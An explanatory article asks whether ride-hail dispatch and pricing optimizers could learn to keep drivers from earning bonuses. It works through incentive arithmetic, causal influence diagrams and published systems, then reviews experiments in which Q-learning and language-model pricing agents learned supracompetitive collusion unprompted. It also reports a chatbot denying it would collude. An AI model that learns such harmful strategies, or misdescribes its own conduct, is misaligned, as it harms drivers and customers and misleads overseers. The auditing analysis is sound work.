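# Can ride-hail algorithms learn to keep drivers from earning bonuses, and how could an auditor tell?

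## How do trip-count bonuses work, and what does a dispatch algorithm decide?

Drivers for ride-hail companies such as Uber and Lyft, and couriers for food-delivery companies such as DoorDash, earn money for each trip and can also earn bonuses. A common kind is the threshold bonus, a lump sum that a worker receives only after completing a set number of trips, or trips in a row, before a deadline. The company that offers the bonus also runs the software that picks a driver for each request and sets what the trip pays. Many drivers say that requests become scarce when they are a trip or two short of a bonus, and some suspect that the software keeps them from reaching it. Whether it could depends on how the bonuses are designed and what the software decides.

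### How the bonuses are built

Uber calls its threshold bonus Quest. *Driver Promotions*, Uber's current page for US drivers, lists as examples an extra $100 for 30 trips over three days, $150 for 45 trips over four days and $40 for 40 trips in a week. Not every driver gets every offer. Uber's *How Quest works* (2022) explains that a driver who gets one picks a tier (a trip target and its reward) before the period starts, and the app then shows how many of the required trips the driver has completed. This number is the driver's bonus progress.

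Doug H's *Quest bonuses on Uber*, a driver's guide from February 2024, shows an offer of $160 for 60 trips. That averages $2.67 a trip, but the driver gets no bonus for the first 59 trips and the full $160 on the 60th. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy* (2026), an analysis of drivers' own trip records, reports average gross pay of $15.78 a trip in that quarter, so the bonus is worth about ten ordinary trips. A quiet hour costs a driver rather little after 20 trips, but it can cost the whole $160 after 59 if the deadline is close.

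Offers vary widely. Doug H also shows one of $10 for 50 trips, or 20 cents a trip, and one of $64 for 16 trips in three hours, which experienced drivers would consider nearly impossible. Some drivers therefore miss a bonus simply because the target was out of reach from the start.

Lyft has used a stricter format, the streak. In the example from Lyft's *Scheduled Ride Streaks* (2018), a driver who starts between 8 and 9 in the morning and completes three rides in a row earns $10. Going offline, missing a request or cancelling a ride breaks the streak, while a cancellation by the passenger doesn't break it or count toward it. A driver who turns down a poor trip therefore loses the bonus, rather than just some time as on a Quest.

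Targets can also be personal. Bird (2025), in *New driver improvements to take your drive further*, announced that Lyft drivers would choose the exact number of rides in their Ride Challenges, and Lyft promises a bigger bonus per ride for a bigger goal (*Tools to take your drive further*). Targets can also be based on earnings. Giles (2024), in *Quest Goals*, told Uber drivers that Quests would now run on earnings, so a well-paid trip would bring them closer to the bonus than a low-paid one, although Uber's current page describes trip counts again. Lyft has also offered earnings guarantees. Under one reproduced on the website Ridesharing Driver, Lyft makes up any shortfall below $135 when a driver completes 10 rides.

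Bonuses are a modest but growing part of most drivers' income. Gridwise's *The 2026 Annual Gig Mobility Report* (2026) puts average rideshare bonus pay at $317.65 for the fourth quarter of 2025, up from $238.97 a year earlier. That is about $24 a week, or roughly one hour's gross pay at the $24.41 per working hour that Gridwise found in the second quarter of 2026. Bonus pay in that quarter was 18.2% higher than a year earlier. These bonus figures do not separate threshold bonuses from other extras. For Uber Eats couriers, Gridwise reports median hourly pay in 2025 of $14.07 from trips alone and $15.03 with promotions and Quest bonuses, so the extras make up about 6% of the higher figure.

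A minimum-pay law for app-based delivery took effect in Seattle in January 2024. Over the law's first 18 months, bonuses and incentives made up only about 0.2% of workers' pay, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Research* (2026), which uses records that the five largest companies had to submit. The office has no such records from before the law, so it cannot say how much of the low share is due to the law. Averages like these understate how much a bonus can matter to a driver who plans a week around one target. The $160 in Doug H's example equals more than six hours of average gross pay.

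### From request to offer

The software gathers requests and free drivers for a few seconds before matching them, which can reduce passengers' total wait. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* gives an example with two passengers. If each request goes immediately to the closest free driver, one passenger waits two minutes and the other nine, for a total of eleven. If the software waits briefly and matches both requests together, each passenger waits four minutes, for a total of eight.

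The system then scores every feasible pairing of a driver with a request. Uber says the factors include distance to the passenger, vehicle type and special requirements such as airport queues. Location matters most, and Uber uses AI to turn straight-line distance into realistic travel time. The dispatch optimizer, the software that decides which driver receives which trip offer, picks the set of pairings with the best total score, using each driver and each request at most once. If another set of pairings has a better total for the whole batch, the driver nearest to a passenger can lose the trip and think they were skipped.

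*Rideshare Transparency* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) describes what Uber calls upfront pricing, under which the platform sets both the passenger's price and the driver's pay before the trip, so the offer comes with a set amount. Software called the pricing optimizer sets the two amounts using attributes such as time, distance, location and vehicle type. In other places, drivers earn a rate-card amount based on distance and time, and learn the total afterwards. The platform keeps what is left of the fare after paying the driver, and this share, called the take rate, varies.

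The driver accepts or declines each request. A completed trip adds one to the count, and a declined request goes to another driver. Low rates can therefore slow a driver's progress toward the bonus just as a lack of requests can, because trips the driver declines as not worth taking don't count.

### Optimizers, objectives and learning

An optimizer is software that searches the permitted options for the one that scores best on a chosen measure, called the objective, such as completed trips, profit or average wait. Staff choose the objective and the constraints. When they cannot write a good score or rule by hand, the software learns from data by estimating one from records of past decisions and what followed them.

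*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a DoorDash system with all of these parts. An optimizer assigns couriers to orders, and its objective trades fast delivery against batching, which means giving one courier several orders at once. About every 20 seconds, a learned policy (a mapping from circumstances to actions) adjusts this trade-off for each store, multiplying the weight on speed by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. The policy's inputs are the store's outstanding deliveries, the typical courier wait there and a measure of how scarce couriers are.

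To collect training data, DoorDash randomly varied the multiplier in 0.5% of its regions at a time and linked each choice to the delivery times that followed. Training favored choices that led to quicker deliveries and less extra courier time. In a two-week experiment across about 4,000 regions, the policy raised the share of batched orders by half a percentage point and cut couriers' active time by 1.3 seconds on average. These effects are small, but the policy learned from the data when a busy store should batch more, without anyone at DoorDash writing a rule for it.

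At Uber the learning goes into the score for each pairing. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a neural network that estimates how valuable it is for a driver to be in a given place at a given time. When a trip takes a driver from situation S to situation S′, training pushes the estimate V(S) towards

γ^ETA · r + γ^ETD · V(S′)

where r is the reward for the trip, ETA the time to the pickup, ETD the time to the destination, and γ a number below 1 that shrinks whatever comes later. Idle spells earn a reward of zero, so places where drivers sit waiting sink in value, and the matching software leans towards trips that end somewhere better. Uber retrains the network weekly, uses it in more than 400 cities and measured a 0.52% rise in driver earnings in its experiments. Lyft's matching software updates its estimates of drivers' future earnings in real time,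 according to *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, which calls this the first documented case of its kind.

Neither Uber nor DoorDash names bonus progress as an input to its dispatch algorithm. For Uber, this is weak evidence that the algorithm ignores bonus progress, because its engineers list only the main dimensions, time and location. Both companies also chose what to publish, so either could have left inputs out.

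A dispatch algorithm's profit objective can explicitly treat a driver's bonus as a cost of choosing that driver. *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at Lyft, studies bonuses for drivers who move to particular zones. In its model, matching a driver in zone i with a passenger in zone j adds p_ij − b_i to profit, where p_ij is the value of the match before any bonus and b_i is the bonus the platform owes the driver. Suppose two drivers in different zones could serve the same passenger, each match is worth $6 before bonuses, and the platform would owe one of the drivers $2. The matches would then add $4 and $6 to profit, so other things equal, the trip goes to the driver without the bonus. These bonuses depend on location rather than trip count, and Xu and colleagues tested the method only computationally.

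### Three causes of the same slowdown

A driver has finished 49 of the 50 trips needed for a bonus by Sunday evening when the app stops sending requests. This could have at least three different causes, and the driver's phone would look the same in each case.

Staff may have deliberately written a rule that saves bonus money by lowering the score of any driver who is about to earn a payout. An investigator would look for evidence of intent in the code, design documents and messages between colleagues.

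A learned policy could also make drivers near a bonus wait longer for trips, without a line of code that requires it. Its inputs would need to include bonus progress or data from which the software could infer it, such as trips completed this week. It would also need an objective that improves when these drivers wait longer. If the records showed that pattern, training could push the policy towards making them wait. Nobody would have asked for this, the designers might not know about it, and a search of their messages could turn up nothing.

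The distinction between the two is not perfectly sharp. In an objective like the one Xu and colleagues use, people deliberately subtract the bonus, but a particular driver's disadvantage results from the arithmetic, not from a written instruction to hold that driver back.

The slowdown may also be unrelated to this driver's bonus. Demand may have dropped for the night. Doug H points out that many drivers can be working on Quests that end at the same time, which leaves too many cars competing for the last trips. In a sense, bonuses cause that slowdown by crowding the road, but the software treats a driver with 49 trips the same as one with 12.

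Blocking means dispatch or pricing decisions that depend on a driver's progress toward a bonus and either make the driver less likely to earn it or delay it. The definition covers both written rules and learned policies, regardless of intent, but excludes crowding. Blocking can take the form of denial, in which the driver never reaches the bonus, or delay, in which the driver reaches it after more unpaid waiting.

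A drop in the offer rate, the chance per minute that a waiting driver receives an offer, can cause both longer waits and missed bonuses. Suppose the rate is 10%. A driver who needs one more offer and has 30 minutes left will get it with probability 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If the rate drops to 5%, the probability falls to 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. Out of a hundred such drivers, about 17 more miss the bonus, and those who still get an offer wait longer for it on average.

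Doug H reports that Uber's support staff will sometimes pay the bonus to a driver who has finished only 95% of the required trips. Delay can cost a driver money even if the driver still reaches the target. Uber's *What is Service Fee Quest* describes a variant in which reaching the target lowers the fee that Uber takes from every later trip until the period ends, so a driver who gets there on the third day instead of the first pays the higher fee for longer.

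Blocking is possible because the platform both owes the bonus and controls the work that earns it. A ride-hail platform decides every few seconds which driver is offered which trip, whereas a shop that promises its sales staff a reward for 60 sales does not usually decide which customer goes to whom. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) reports that platform companies in general set pay rates unilaterally and use algorithms to regulate how often each worker receives job requests and how profitable those requests are. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, who interviewed nine drivers and analyzed more than a million Reddit posts and comments, found that drivers lacked the information they needed about promotions, fares, routes and the allocation of trips.

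## When would an optimizer gain by keeping a driver short of a bonus?

Suppose a dispatch optimizer maximizes the platform's profit and counts bonus payments as a cost. A passenger requests a ride late on Sunday, and two drivers are free. Driver A has completed 95 of the 96 trips needed for a $100 bonus and is 3 minutes away. Driver C has completed 20 of 96, has no realistic chance of the bonus and is 7 minutes away. Each minute of driving to a pickup costs the platform $0.50, so sending C costs $2 more than sending A. An optimizer that considered only pickup time would send A.

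### The bonus cost of one trip

If A gets this trip, the platform owes $100. If C gets it, A may still find a last trip before the deadline. Call the probability of that q. The platform then expects to pay A 100q dollars, so giving A this trip adds

100 − 100q = 100(1 − q)

dollars of expected bonus cost. At q = 0.9 that is $10. Sending C saves the $10 at the price of $2 in extra driving, so the optimizer picks C. The switch pays whenever 100(1 − q) is more than 2, that is, whenever q is below 0.98. At q = 0.9 it would even pay to choose a driver almost 20 minutes farther away than A. A real platform would stop well short of that, because passengers cancel when the wait is long, and a flat price per minute ignores this.

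Any trip, not only the last one, raises the expected bonus cost by the size of the bonus times the chance that this trip decides whether the driver earns it. Suppose a driver has 90 trips and will have ten more chances before the deadline, each independently leading to a completed trip with probability 0.6. The driver needs five of those ten with the present trip and six without it. The present trip decides the outcome only if exactly five of the ten are completed, which has a probability of about 0.20. It adds about $20 of expected bonus cost, twice as much as A's trip does at q = 0.9. The added cost is close to zero for C, who will miss the bonus either way, and for a driver with 95 trips and two days left, who will earn it either way. So if an optimizer did block drivers to save bonus money, it would slow them most when the outcome was most in doubt, which could be several trips before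 the target.

The value of q also depends on what the software does next. Suppose A has an hour left after this request, and in each ten-minute stretch there is a 50% chance that A is the closest driver to a new passenger. If the software always sends the closest driver from now on, the chance that A gets no requests in any of the six stretches is 0.5^6, or 1.6%, so q is 0.984. Passing A over once would save $1.56 but cost $2, so it isn't worth doing.

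But if the software will also pass A over the next time, A needs to be closest at least twice, and q drops to 0.89. If it will pass A over two more times, q is 0.66, and if it always picks someone else, q is 0. If the alternative driver is always 4 minutes farther away, passing A over for the whole hour costs $2 now and about $6 later on average, and it saves the full $100. An optimizer that plans the whole hour would therefore start passing A over immediately, even though one that evaluates each request separately would not do so at this point.

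Software that does not plan ahead could still gradually learn to keep drivers short of a bonus. If it estimates q from past records, and those records come to include drivers it has passed over, the estimate falls at the next retraining. More drivers then drop below 0.98, the software passes them over too, and the estimate falls again.

### What a missed bonus costs the platform

A driver who misses a bonus by one trip may stop working for the platform. Suppose a miss raises the chance that A quits by 6 percentage points, and A is worth $2,000 to the platform in future profit. Denying the bonus then saves $100 but loses an expected 0.06 × $2,000 = $120 in future profit. If the chance of quitting rises by only 3 points, the expected loss is $60 and the platform still comes out ahead by $40, before counting the extra driving. The platform breaks even at an increase of 5 points, or slightly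 less once the extra driving is included. The same threshold applies to a single decision at q = 0.9, where sending C creates a 10% chance that A misses the bonus. Sending C then saves an expected $10 in bonus and loses an expected $12 or $6 in future profit.

These figures are invented, but they show why the objective's time horizon matters. If A's $2,000 arrives as $100 a month over 20 months, an objective that counts only the next month's profit includes just $6 of the $120 loss, so denying the bonus looks profitable. An optimizer with such a short horizon can therefore learn to keep drivers from earning bonuses, even though each denial would leave the company $20 worse off overall.

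Besides leading drivers to quit, denying bonuses can weaken the response that platforms pay bonuses to get. That response can be valuable. Xu and colleagues, whose model subtracts location bonuses from the value of each match, compared their software's bonuses with no bonuses in simulated markets. The bonuses raised profit by 62% when there was one available driver for every five requests and by 13% when drivers outnumbered requests. Drivers in the model trust the posted bonus. If real drivers came to expect denial, they would respond less to every later offer, including those the platform intended to pay.

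A simpler way for a company to spend less on bonuses is to change the offers. *A General Framework for Budgeted Threshold Incentives on Request* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the Chinese delivery company Meituan that picks trip targets and rewards for groups of couriers days ahead, within a budget. According to the paper, a target that a courier would reach anyway buys no extra work, and couriers ignore one that is far out of reach. A good target is just above a courier's usual volume.

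A platform can trim its bonus spending before the week begins, which weakens the case that it would need to block anyone. But targets just above drivers' usual volume will leave many of them close to the target as the deadline approaches. A single trip has the largest effect on the expected payout at that point, so well-designed bonuses also create the situations in which blocking would save the most.

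### Delay and low offers

Delaying a bonus can be profitable even if the platform is certain to pay it eventually. Wu and colleagues at Meituan, citing earlier research on drivers, say that a threshold changes a driver's behavior only until the driver reaches it. Suppose A plans to go home after trip 96. A concert ends in an hour, and if A is still working then, the platform can serve two more passengers at a profit of $5 each. Sending C instead of A now costs $2 in extra driving but keeps A working, which gains the platform $10. A still receives the $100 bonus, but an hour later.

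The platform saves no bonus money here, so an optimizer can gain from the delay even if its objective ignores bonus cost and counts only completed trips. Because an idle driver serves nobody, holding A back makes sense only if drivers will be scarcer relative to demand later than they are now.

The method of Xu and colleagues calculates how much profit one more available driver would add in each zone. When it values a bonus, it includes the value of the drivers the bonus keeps from going offline. They use this to decide where to pay bonuses, not to prolong anyone's work. A dispatch optimizer that delayed drivers' progress toward a bonus for the reason above would need a similar calculation.

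The pricing optimizer could also slow a driver down by offering so little that the driver declines. This works poorly on a driver in A's position. At q = 0.9, taking the trip raises A's expected bonus by $10, the same amount it adds to the platform's expected cost, so A should accept even a trip that loses up to $10 before counting the bonus. The software might do better by offering A less, but enough that A still accepts. The platform would then recover some of the bonus money, but this would not be blocking, since A completes the trip and earns the bonus. Drivers are more likely to refuse low offers earlier in the week, when one trip hardly changes their chances of earning the bonus, but each refusal then saves the platform little.

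Streak bonuses are easier to block because one bad offer can end the streak. On the Lyft streak that paid $10 for three rides in a row, missing a request ended the streak. A driver with two rides done would refuse a trip that was sure to lose more than $10, such as a short ride with a very long drive to the pickup, and would lose the bonus by refusing.

Low pay can also reduce the number of offers a driver receives. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes dispatch software that the Chinese ride-hail company DiDi fully deployed in a major city outside China. The software multiplies the score of each driver-passenger pairing by the estimated probability that the trip will be completed, and drops pairings whose probability is below a threshold. If a pricing system lowered A's pay and the estimate took this into account, the software would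 drop some of A's pairings before A saw an offer.

The effect could just as well go the other way. A driver who needs one more trip for a bonus rarely turns one down. If the completion estimate used bonus progress, A might score as unusually reliable and get more trips. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues describe the estimate's inputs only as contextual features of the pairing, so it is unclear whether bonus progress is one of them.

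### What a learned policy would need

A programmer could write the term 100(1 − q) into a dispatch score. A policy can learn to deny bonuses without that instruction only if three conditions hold at the same time.

Software can learn to keep drivers short of a bonus only if paying the bonus worsens its score on the objective, either because the objective subtracts bonus payments or because the software works under a bonus budget. For software to learn to delay a bonus, the objective can instead reward something that rises when drivers stay online, such as completed trips. In both cases, the inputs must reveal bonus progress, directly or through a proxy. The records the software learns from must also include drivers close to a bonus who got a trip and similar drivers who did not, and show whether each later received the bonus.

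The amount of data is unlikely to be an obstacle, since Lyft's system makes hundreds of millions of matches a year, according to *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*. If the software had passed over 100 drivers in A's position and 90 of them had earned the bonus anyway, it could estimate q as 0.9 with a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from the break-even value of 0.98. Linking a dispatch decision on Thursday to a bonus that the platform pays after Sunday is harder, and a system that counts only what happens in the next few hours would not make the connection.

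Variety matters because a policy cannot learn much about choices that never appear in its records. Wu, Li and Qin (2022), in *Spatio-temporal Incentives Optimization for Ride-hailing Services with Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train software only on DiDi's past trips. They restrict it to actions that occur in the data for similar situations, since its estimates for anything else would be unreliable. A dispatch policy trained this way could not learn to pass A over if the closest driver had always received the trip. Batch matching already provides some variety because it does not always pick the closest driver.

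Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a general method for working out which incentives a design can create. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the decision, one or more nodes are the objective, and arrows into the decision show what the software can observe. For the dispatch example, one chain in the diagram would be

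choice of driver → A's final trip count → bonus payment → profit

Two of their definitions fit the example closely. An instrumental control incentive means the software can gain by influencing some variable X. U is the score on the objective, and U_{X_d} is the score if X took the value it would have had under decision d while everything else stayed the same. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, the expected values of U_{X_d} and U differ given what the software observes. In the example, the optimal choice at q = 0.9 is C. If C's 7-minute pickup stays the same but the bonus payment is what it would have been had A got the trip, the expected payment rises from $90 to $100 and profit falls by $10, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the bonus payment.

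A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision in some circumstances when X changes. Driver A's progress toward the bonus has one, because the optimizer would give A the trip if A had 20 trips, but not at 95.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone shows where these incentives can arise. An instrumental control incentive on X is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the objective. A response incentive on X is possible exactly when a path of arrows still runs from X to the decision after we delete every input that cannot help predict the objective.

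An engineer can use these tests to check a proposed fix. Suppose the company removes bonus payments from the objective. The chain above no longer reaches the objective, so the incentive to deny the bonus is gone. But if drivers log off after reaching the target, another chain remains:

choice of driver → A's trip count → whether A stays online → later completed trips

If later trips are part of the objective, an incentive to delay A is still possible.

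Suppose the company instead hides bonus progress from the software but leaves in A's earnings for the week. Completed trips affect those earnings, so they can still influence the software's decision. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with software that predicts students' grades. The software doesn't receive an applicant's race, but it does receive the applicant's high school, which race can influence. In their example, the incentive to respond to race disappears only when the software no longer receives the high school.

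They also discuss a different remedy, for software that recommends posts and could gain clicks by changing users' opinions. Its designers can reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences, so that changing opinions doesn't increase its reward. Similarly, a ride-hail platform could charge the dispatch optimizer a fixed estimate of the week's bonus cost, made before the week begins. The charge would be the same whether A or C got the trip. The only remaining difference would be the $2 of extra driving, so A would get the trip. The Meituan software already produces estimates of this kind by multiplying each reward by the probability that a courier will earn it.

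The diagrams do not show how strong an incentive is. Every arrow is the same at q = 0.99 as at q = 0.9, yet the best choice at q = 0.99 is A. The diagrams also describe optimal policies, and a trained policy may fall well short of optimal. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether learning algorithms find harmful strategies that nobody asked for.

### What published systems optimize

Several companies have published the design of software that assigns trips or sets incentives. *Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (Shang, Qin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DiDi chose personalized programs meant to help drivers finish more orders. *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ong, Freund and Crapis, 2021) covers Lyft's bonuses for drivers who move to busy areas. The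 table compares these designs and the systems above with the conditions for learned blocking.

| Company and source | What the software decides | Objective | Main inputs described | Bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft, *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* | Who gets a trip | Drivers' long-term earnings | Place, time, vehicle type, local supply and demand, fares | None in the published state, reward or score |
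| DiDi, Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues | Who gets a trip | Fares and future value, less penalties, weighted by chance of completion | Driver location, trip price, features of the pairing | None in the published formulas |
| DiDi, Shang and colleagues | Which program to recommend to a driver | More finished orders | Driver's characteristics and past responses | Driver programs, terms not specified |
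| DiDi, Wu and colleagues | Passenger discounts | Added fare revenue, within a budget | Place, time, supply and demand | Passenger discounts, not driver bonuses |
| Lyft, Ong and colleagues | Where to offer bonuses, and to whom | Short-run fare revenue, within a budget | Available drivers, demand and bonus budget by location | Location bonuses |
| Research model, Xu and colleagues | Location bonuses and matches | Value of matches minus bonus payments | Requests and drivers by zone, expected driver responses | Location bonuses |
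| Meituan, Wu and colleagues | Trip targets and rewards | Extra deliveries, within a budget | Couriers' past activity, short trials | Trip-count bonuses |

The published formulas for the two dispatch systems in the table include no trip-count bonus. Meituan's software handles trip-count bonuses but does not assign orders. Xu and colleagues come closest to combining order assignment with bonuses, but they cover only location bonuses.

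Lyft's published design gives the software little basis for singling out a driver who is close to a bonus. The software estimates the value of having a driver at a given place and time by averaging over drivers. In the paper's example, one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, so the value for any driver starting there at that hour is $225. If A and C were in the same place with the same type of vehicle, their estimated future earnings would be identical, regardless of their trip counts.

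Lyft's software scores a trip by how much it adds to the driver's earnings. If Lyft included bonuses in those earnings, giving A the trip would score $10 higher at q = 0.9, and the software would favor A. Including the bonus in an objective therefore encourages blocking only if the bonus counts as a cost to the platform rather than as income for the driver.

But Lyft's engineers call their published model simplified and list some features it leaves out, including cancellations, swapping a driver to a different rider, and matching drivers before their current trip ends. The list does not mention bonus progress, but it only gives examples, so it does not show whether Lyft's full system uses bonus progress.

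DiDi's dispatch score has the general form

completion probability × (weighted fare + weighted future value − weighted penalty)

where the future value reflects how much better or worse the destination is than the driver's present location. The penalty is a slot for whatever the business wants to discourage, and Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues fill it with pickup distance in their simulations. An engineer could put expected bonus cost there. They do not report doing so, and their learning method leans against it: they treat marketing incentives and surge prices as noise and replace each trip's price with a running average for the area. That would blur any bonus built into the price of a trip, although a lump sum for 96 trips is not in the price to begin with.

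DiDi also reportedly adjusted the software during live tests because of business constraints, making exceptions for special cases such as new drivers and orders that had waited a long time. So a working system can have rules about particular kinds of drivers that don't appear in its main formula.

The missing elements exist elsewhere in the industry. DiDi's program software is the clearest case of a learned policy that uses personal data about drivers, including their characteristics and past responses. In tests in three cities, Shang and colleagues found that drivers assigned to the new policy finished 11.7% more orders and earned 8.7% more than drivers under the old one. They do not specify what the programs paid or whether those payments counted against the policy.

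Companies can also estimate the probability that a worker will reach a target. Wu and colleagues at Meituan replayed 45 weeks of records from 3,000 couriers and forecast how many would reach each target. When they predicted a single number of deliveries for each courier, the forecast share who earned a reward was off by a median of 66.9 percentage points. Predicting the full range of likely outcomes cut the error to 4.0 points. These forecasts cover a whole week and would need updating to give q for the last hour, but the same kind of calculation applies.

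Bonus costs are more likely to enter a dispatch objective through a budget than through a deliberate decision to save on payouts. Ong and colleagues report that an early version of Lyft's location bonuses overspent its budget by up to 15 times, and that Lyft had to withdraw the product from a major city. Lyft then built software that tracks the money available at each location and chooses which drivers to reward and how to fund each reward. A driver qualifies by entering the area but receives the money only after completing the next ride, which Lyft's dispatch software assigns.

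In the surge-map model of Xu and colleagues, when the budget limits spending, each dollar of bonus counts as 1 + λ dollars in the choice of matches, where λ is the extra profit that one more dollar of budget would bring. If λ were 0.5, the $10 expected bonus cost in the example would count as $15, which would strengthen the case for sending C. A bonus budget could create the same pressure in dispatch software that maximizes only fares, because passing over A would free money for other uses.

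A budget can limit underspending as well as overspending. Meituan's operators accept spending between 80% and 120% of the planned amount, so spending less than 80% also misses the plan. If a dispatch system worked under the same limits, denying more bonuses would stop being useful once spending had fallen to 80% of the plan.

The published time horizons are short. Lyft describes a driver's value as expected earnings over the following hours. DiDi's discount software ends its calculation at midnight. Xu and colleagues' model covers one decision period, which they suggest repeating about every two minutes, though it allows adjustments for later effects. None of these calculations would include the $120 a platform loses when a driver becomes more likely to quit over the following months, unless someone added it.

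An optimizer with a short horizon can also miss the bonus, depending on when the platform records it. If the platform records the $100 only when the week closes, software that optimizes over the next few hours gains nothing by denying A a 96th trip on a Thursday. But if the platform records the cost as soon as A completes that trip, the software counts the saving from passing A over and not the later loss from A quitting. The timing could therefore determine whether a profit-seeking dispatch system gains anything from blocking, even though it could look like a minor accounting matter to the people who choose it.

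## Do learning algorithms find harmful strategies that nobody asked for?

Even if passing over driver A would raise profit, a learning algorithm might not discover that strategy. The best evidence on whether algorithms discover such strategies comes from pricing. Economists put pricing algorithms in simulated markets, give them no goal except profit, and check whether prices become supracompetitive, meaning that they settle above the level that independent competition would produce. The algorithms' objective doesn't include customers' interests, much as the objective of a profit-maximizing dispatch optimizer doesn't include drivers' interests.

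### Two algorithms and a forced price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses a market that many later experiments copy. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. Each period, the firms set their prices simultaneously, and customers buy one of the products or nothing. If each firm charges what is best for itself given the other's price, both charge about 1.47 and earn about 0.22 per period. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.93 and earn about 0.34 per period from each. But a firm whose rival charges 1.93 can earn more by undercutting it, so competition should pull prices down.

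Each firm leaves its pricing to a Q-learning algorithm, which keeps a table of estimates. The algorithm chooses among 15 prices. Its situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 cells in the table. The cell Q(s, a) holds the estimated value, now and later, of charging price a in situation s. After each period the algorithm updates one cell:

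new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the situation that follows, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in that new situation. The discount factor δ, which is below 1, discounts future profit. The learning rate α is 0.15 in the main experiment. If a cell holds 5.0 and the term in brackets equals 6.0, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × 6.0 = 5.15.

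At first the algorithm picks prices at random, which fills in the table. The chance of a random pick shrinks over time, from 67% after 100,000 periods to under 2% after a million. Otherwise, the algorithm picks the price with the highest estimate. The two algorithms cannot communicate, and their code contains no instruction to cooperate or retaliate.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, stopping each one when neither algorithm's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the result by the profit gain,

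Δ = (π̄ − π^N) / (π^M − π^N)

where π̄ is the average profit per firm, π^N the profit under competition and π^M the profit under monopoly. Competition gives 0 and monopoly gives 1. The average was 0.85, which means each firm earned about 0.32 per period instead of 0.22. Across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of random experimentation, Δ stayed between 0.70 and 0.90.

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut its rival for a single period, then let it set its own prices again. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When both firms had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 before recovering, and the firm that had cut first lost 3% to 4% of its long-run profit on average. Even the cut that earned the most in the short run lost money overall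 in more than 95% of cases. The algorithms had learned through trial and error alone to punish undercutting and then return to higher prices.

### German gas stations

Evidence from real markets is scarcer, because firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews the field studies, including one of German gas stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). In places where two stations compete, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

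That comparison helps because pricing software could raise margins just by predicting demand better, in which case a station that adopted it alone should benefit too. An increase only when both stations use the software suggests that competition between them has weakened. It doesn't show whether the algorithms learned to punish price cuts or whether their owners wanted higher prices. Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, so adopters may differ from other stations in other ways.

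### Language models that set prices

Q-learning is slow. At mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years at one price change every five minutes. The algorithms began to raise prices well before that, and a firm could do much of the training in simulation, but the delay made some economists doubt that such algorithms would collude in practice.

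Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to follow written instructions, need no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in nearly the same market for 300 periods. Each period, a copy received its firm's cost, recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its top priority was the firm's long-run profit. It was not told that its rival was also software.

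Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One added only that the model should avoid actions that undermine profitability. The other told the model that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, with total profits close to the monopoly level. The main results held when they repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

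A manager choosing between those two wordings would have little reason to expect one to lead to higher prices than the other. Asking the software wouldn't help much either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no.

They also tested why prices stayed high. Because the market is a simulation, they could restart a run at any period, replace the model's notes and compare the new price with the original. Notes that warned against a price war raised the price by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Notes that recommended undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Each replacement also erased the model's other notes. That alone could have affected prices, but it can't easily explain why they moved in opposite directions. So warnings about price wars in the notes are one cause of the high prices, though the measured effect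 is small.

### What happens when sellers differ

In the main experiments above, both firms use the same algorithm. Real competitors usually differ in their software, their goals and what they know. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such differences in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose weights are public. They varied a seller's patience by telling it to maximize profit over a longer or shorter period. In another test, they gave one seller less access to its competitors' past prices.

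| Sellers in the tests by Keppo and colleagues | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with full price data, one with less | 7% |
| One patient model, one Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient model, one Q-learning algorithm that has stopped learning | 2% |
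| One large and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

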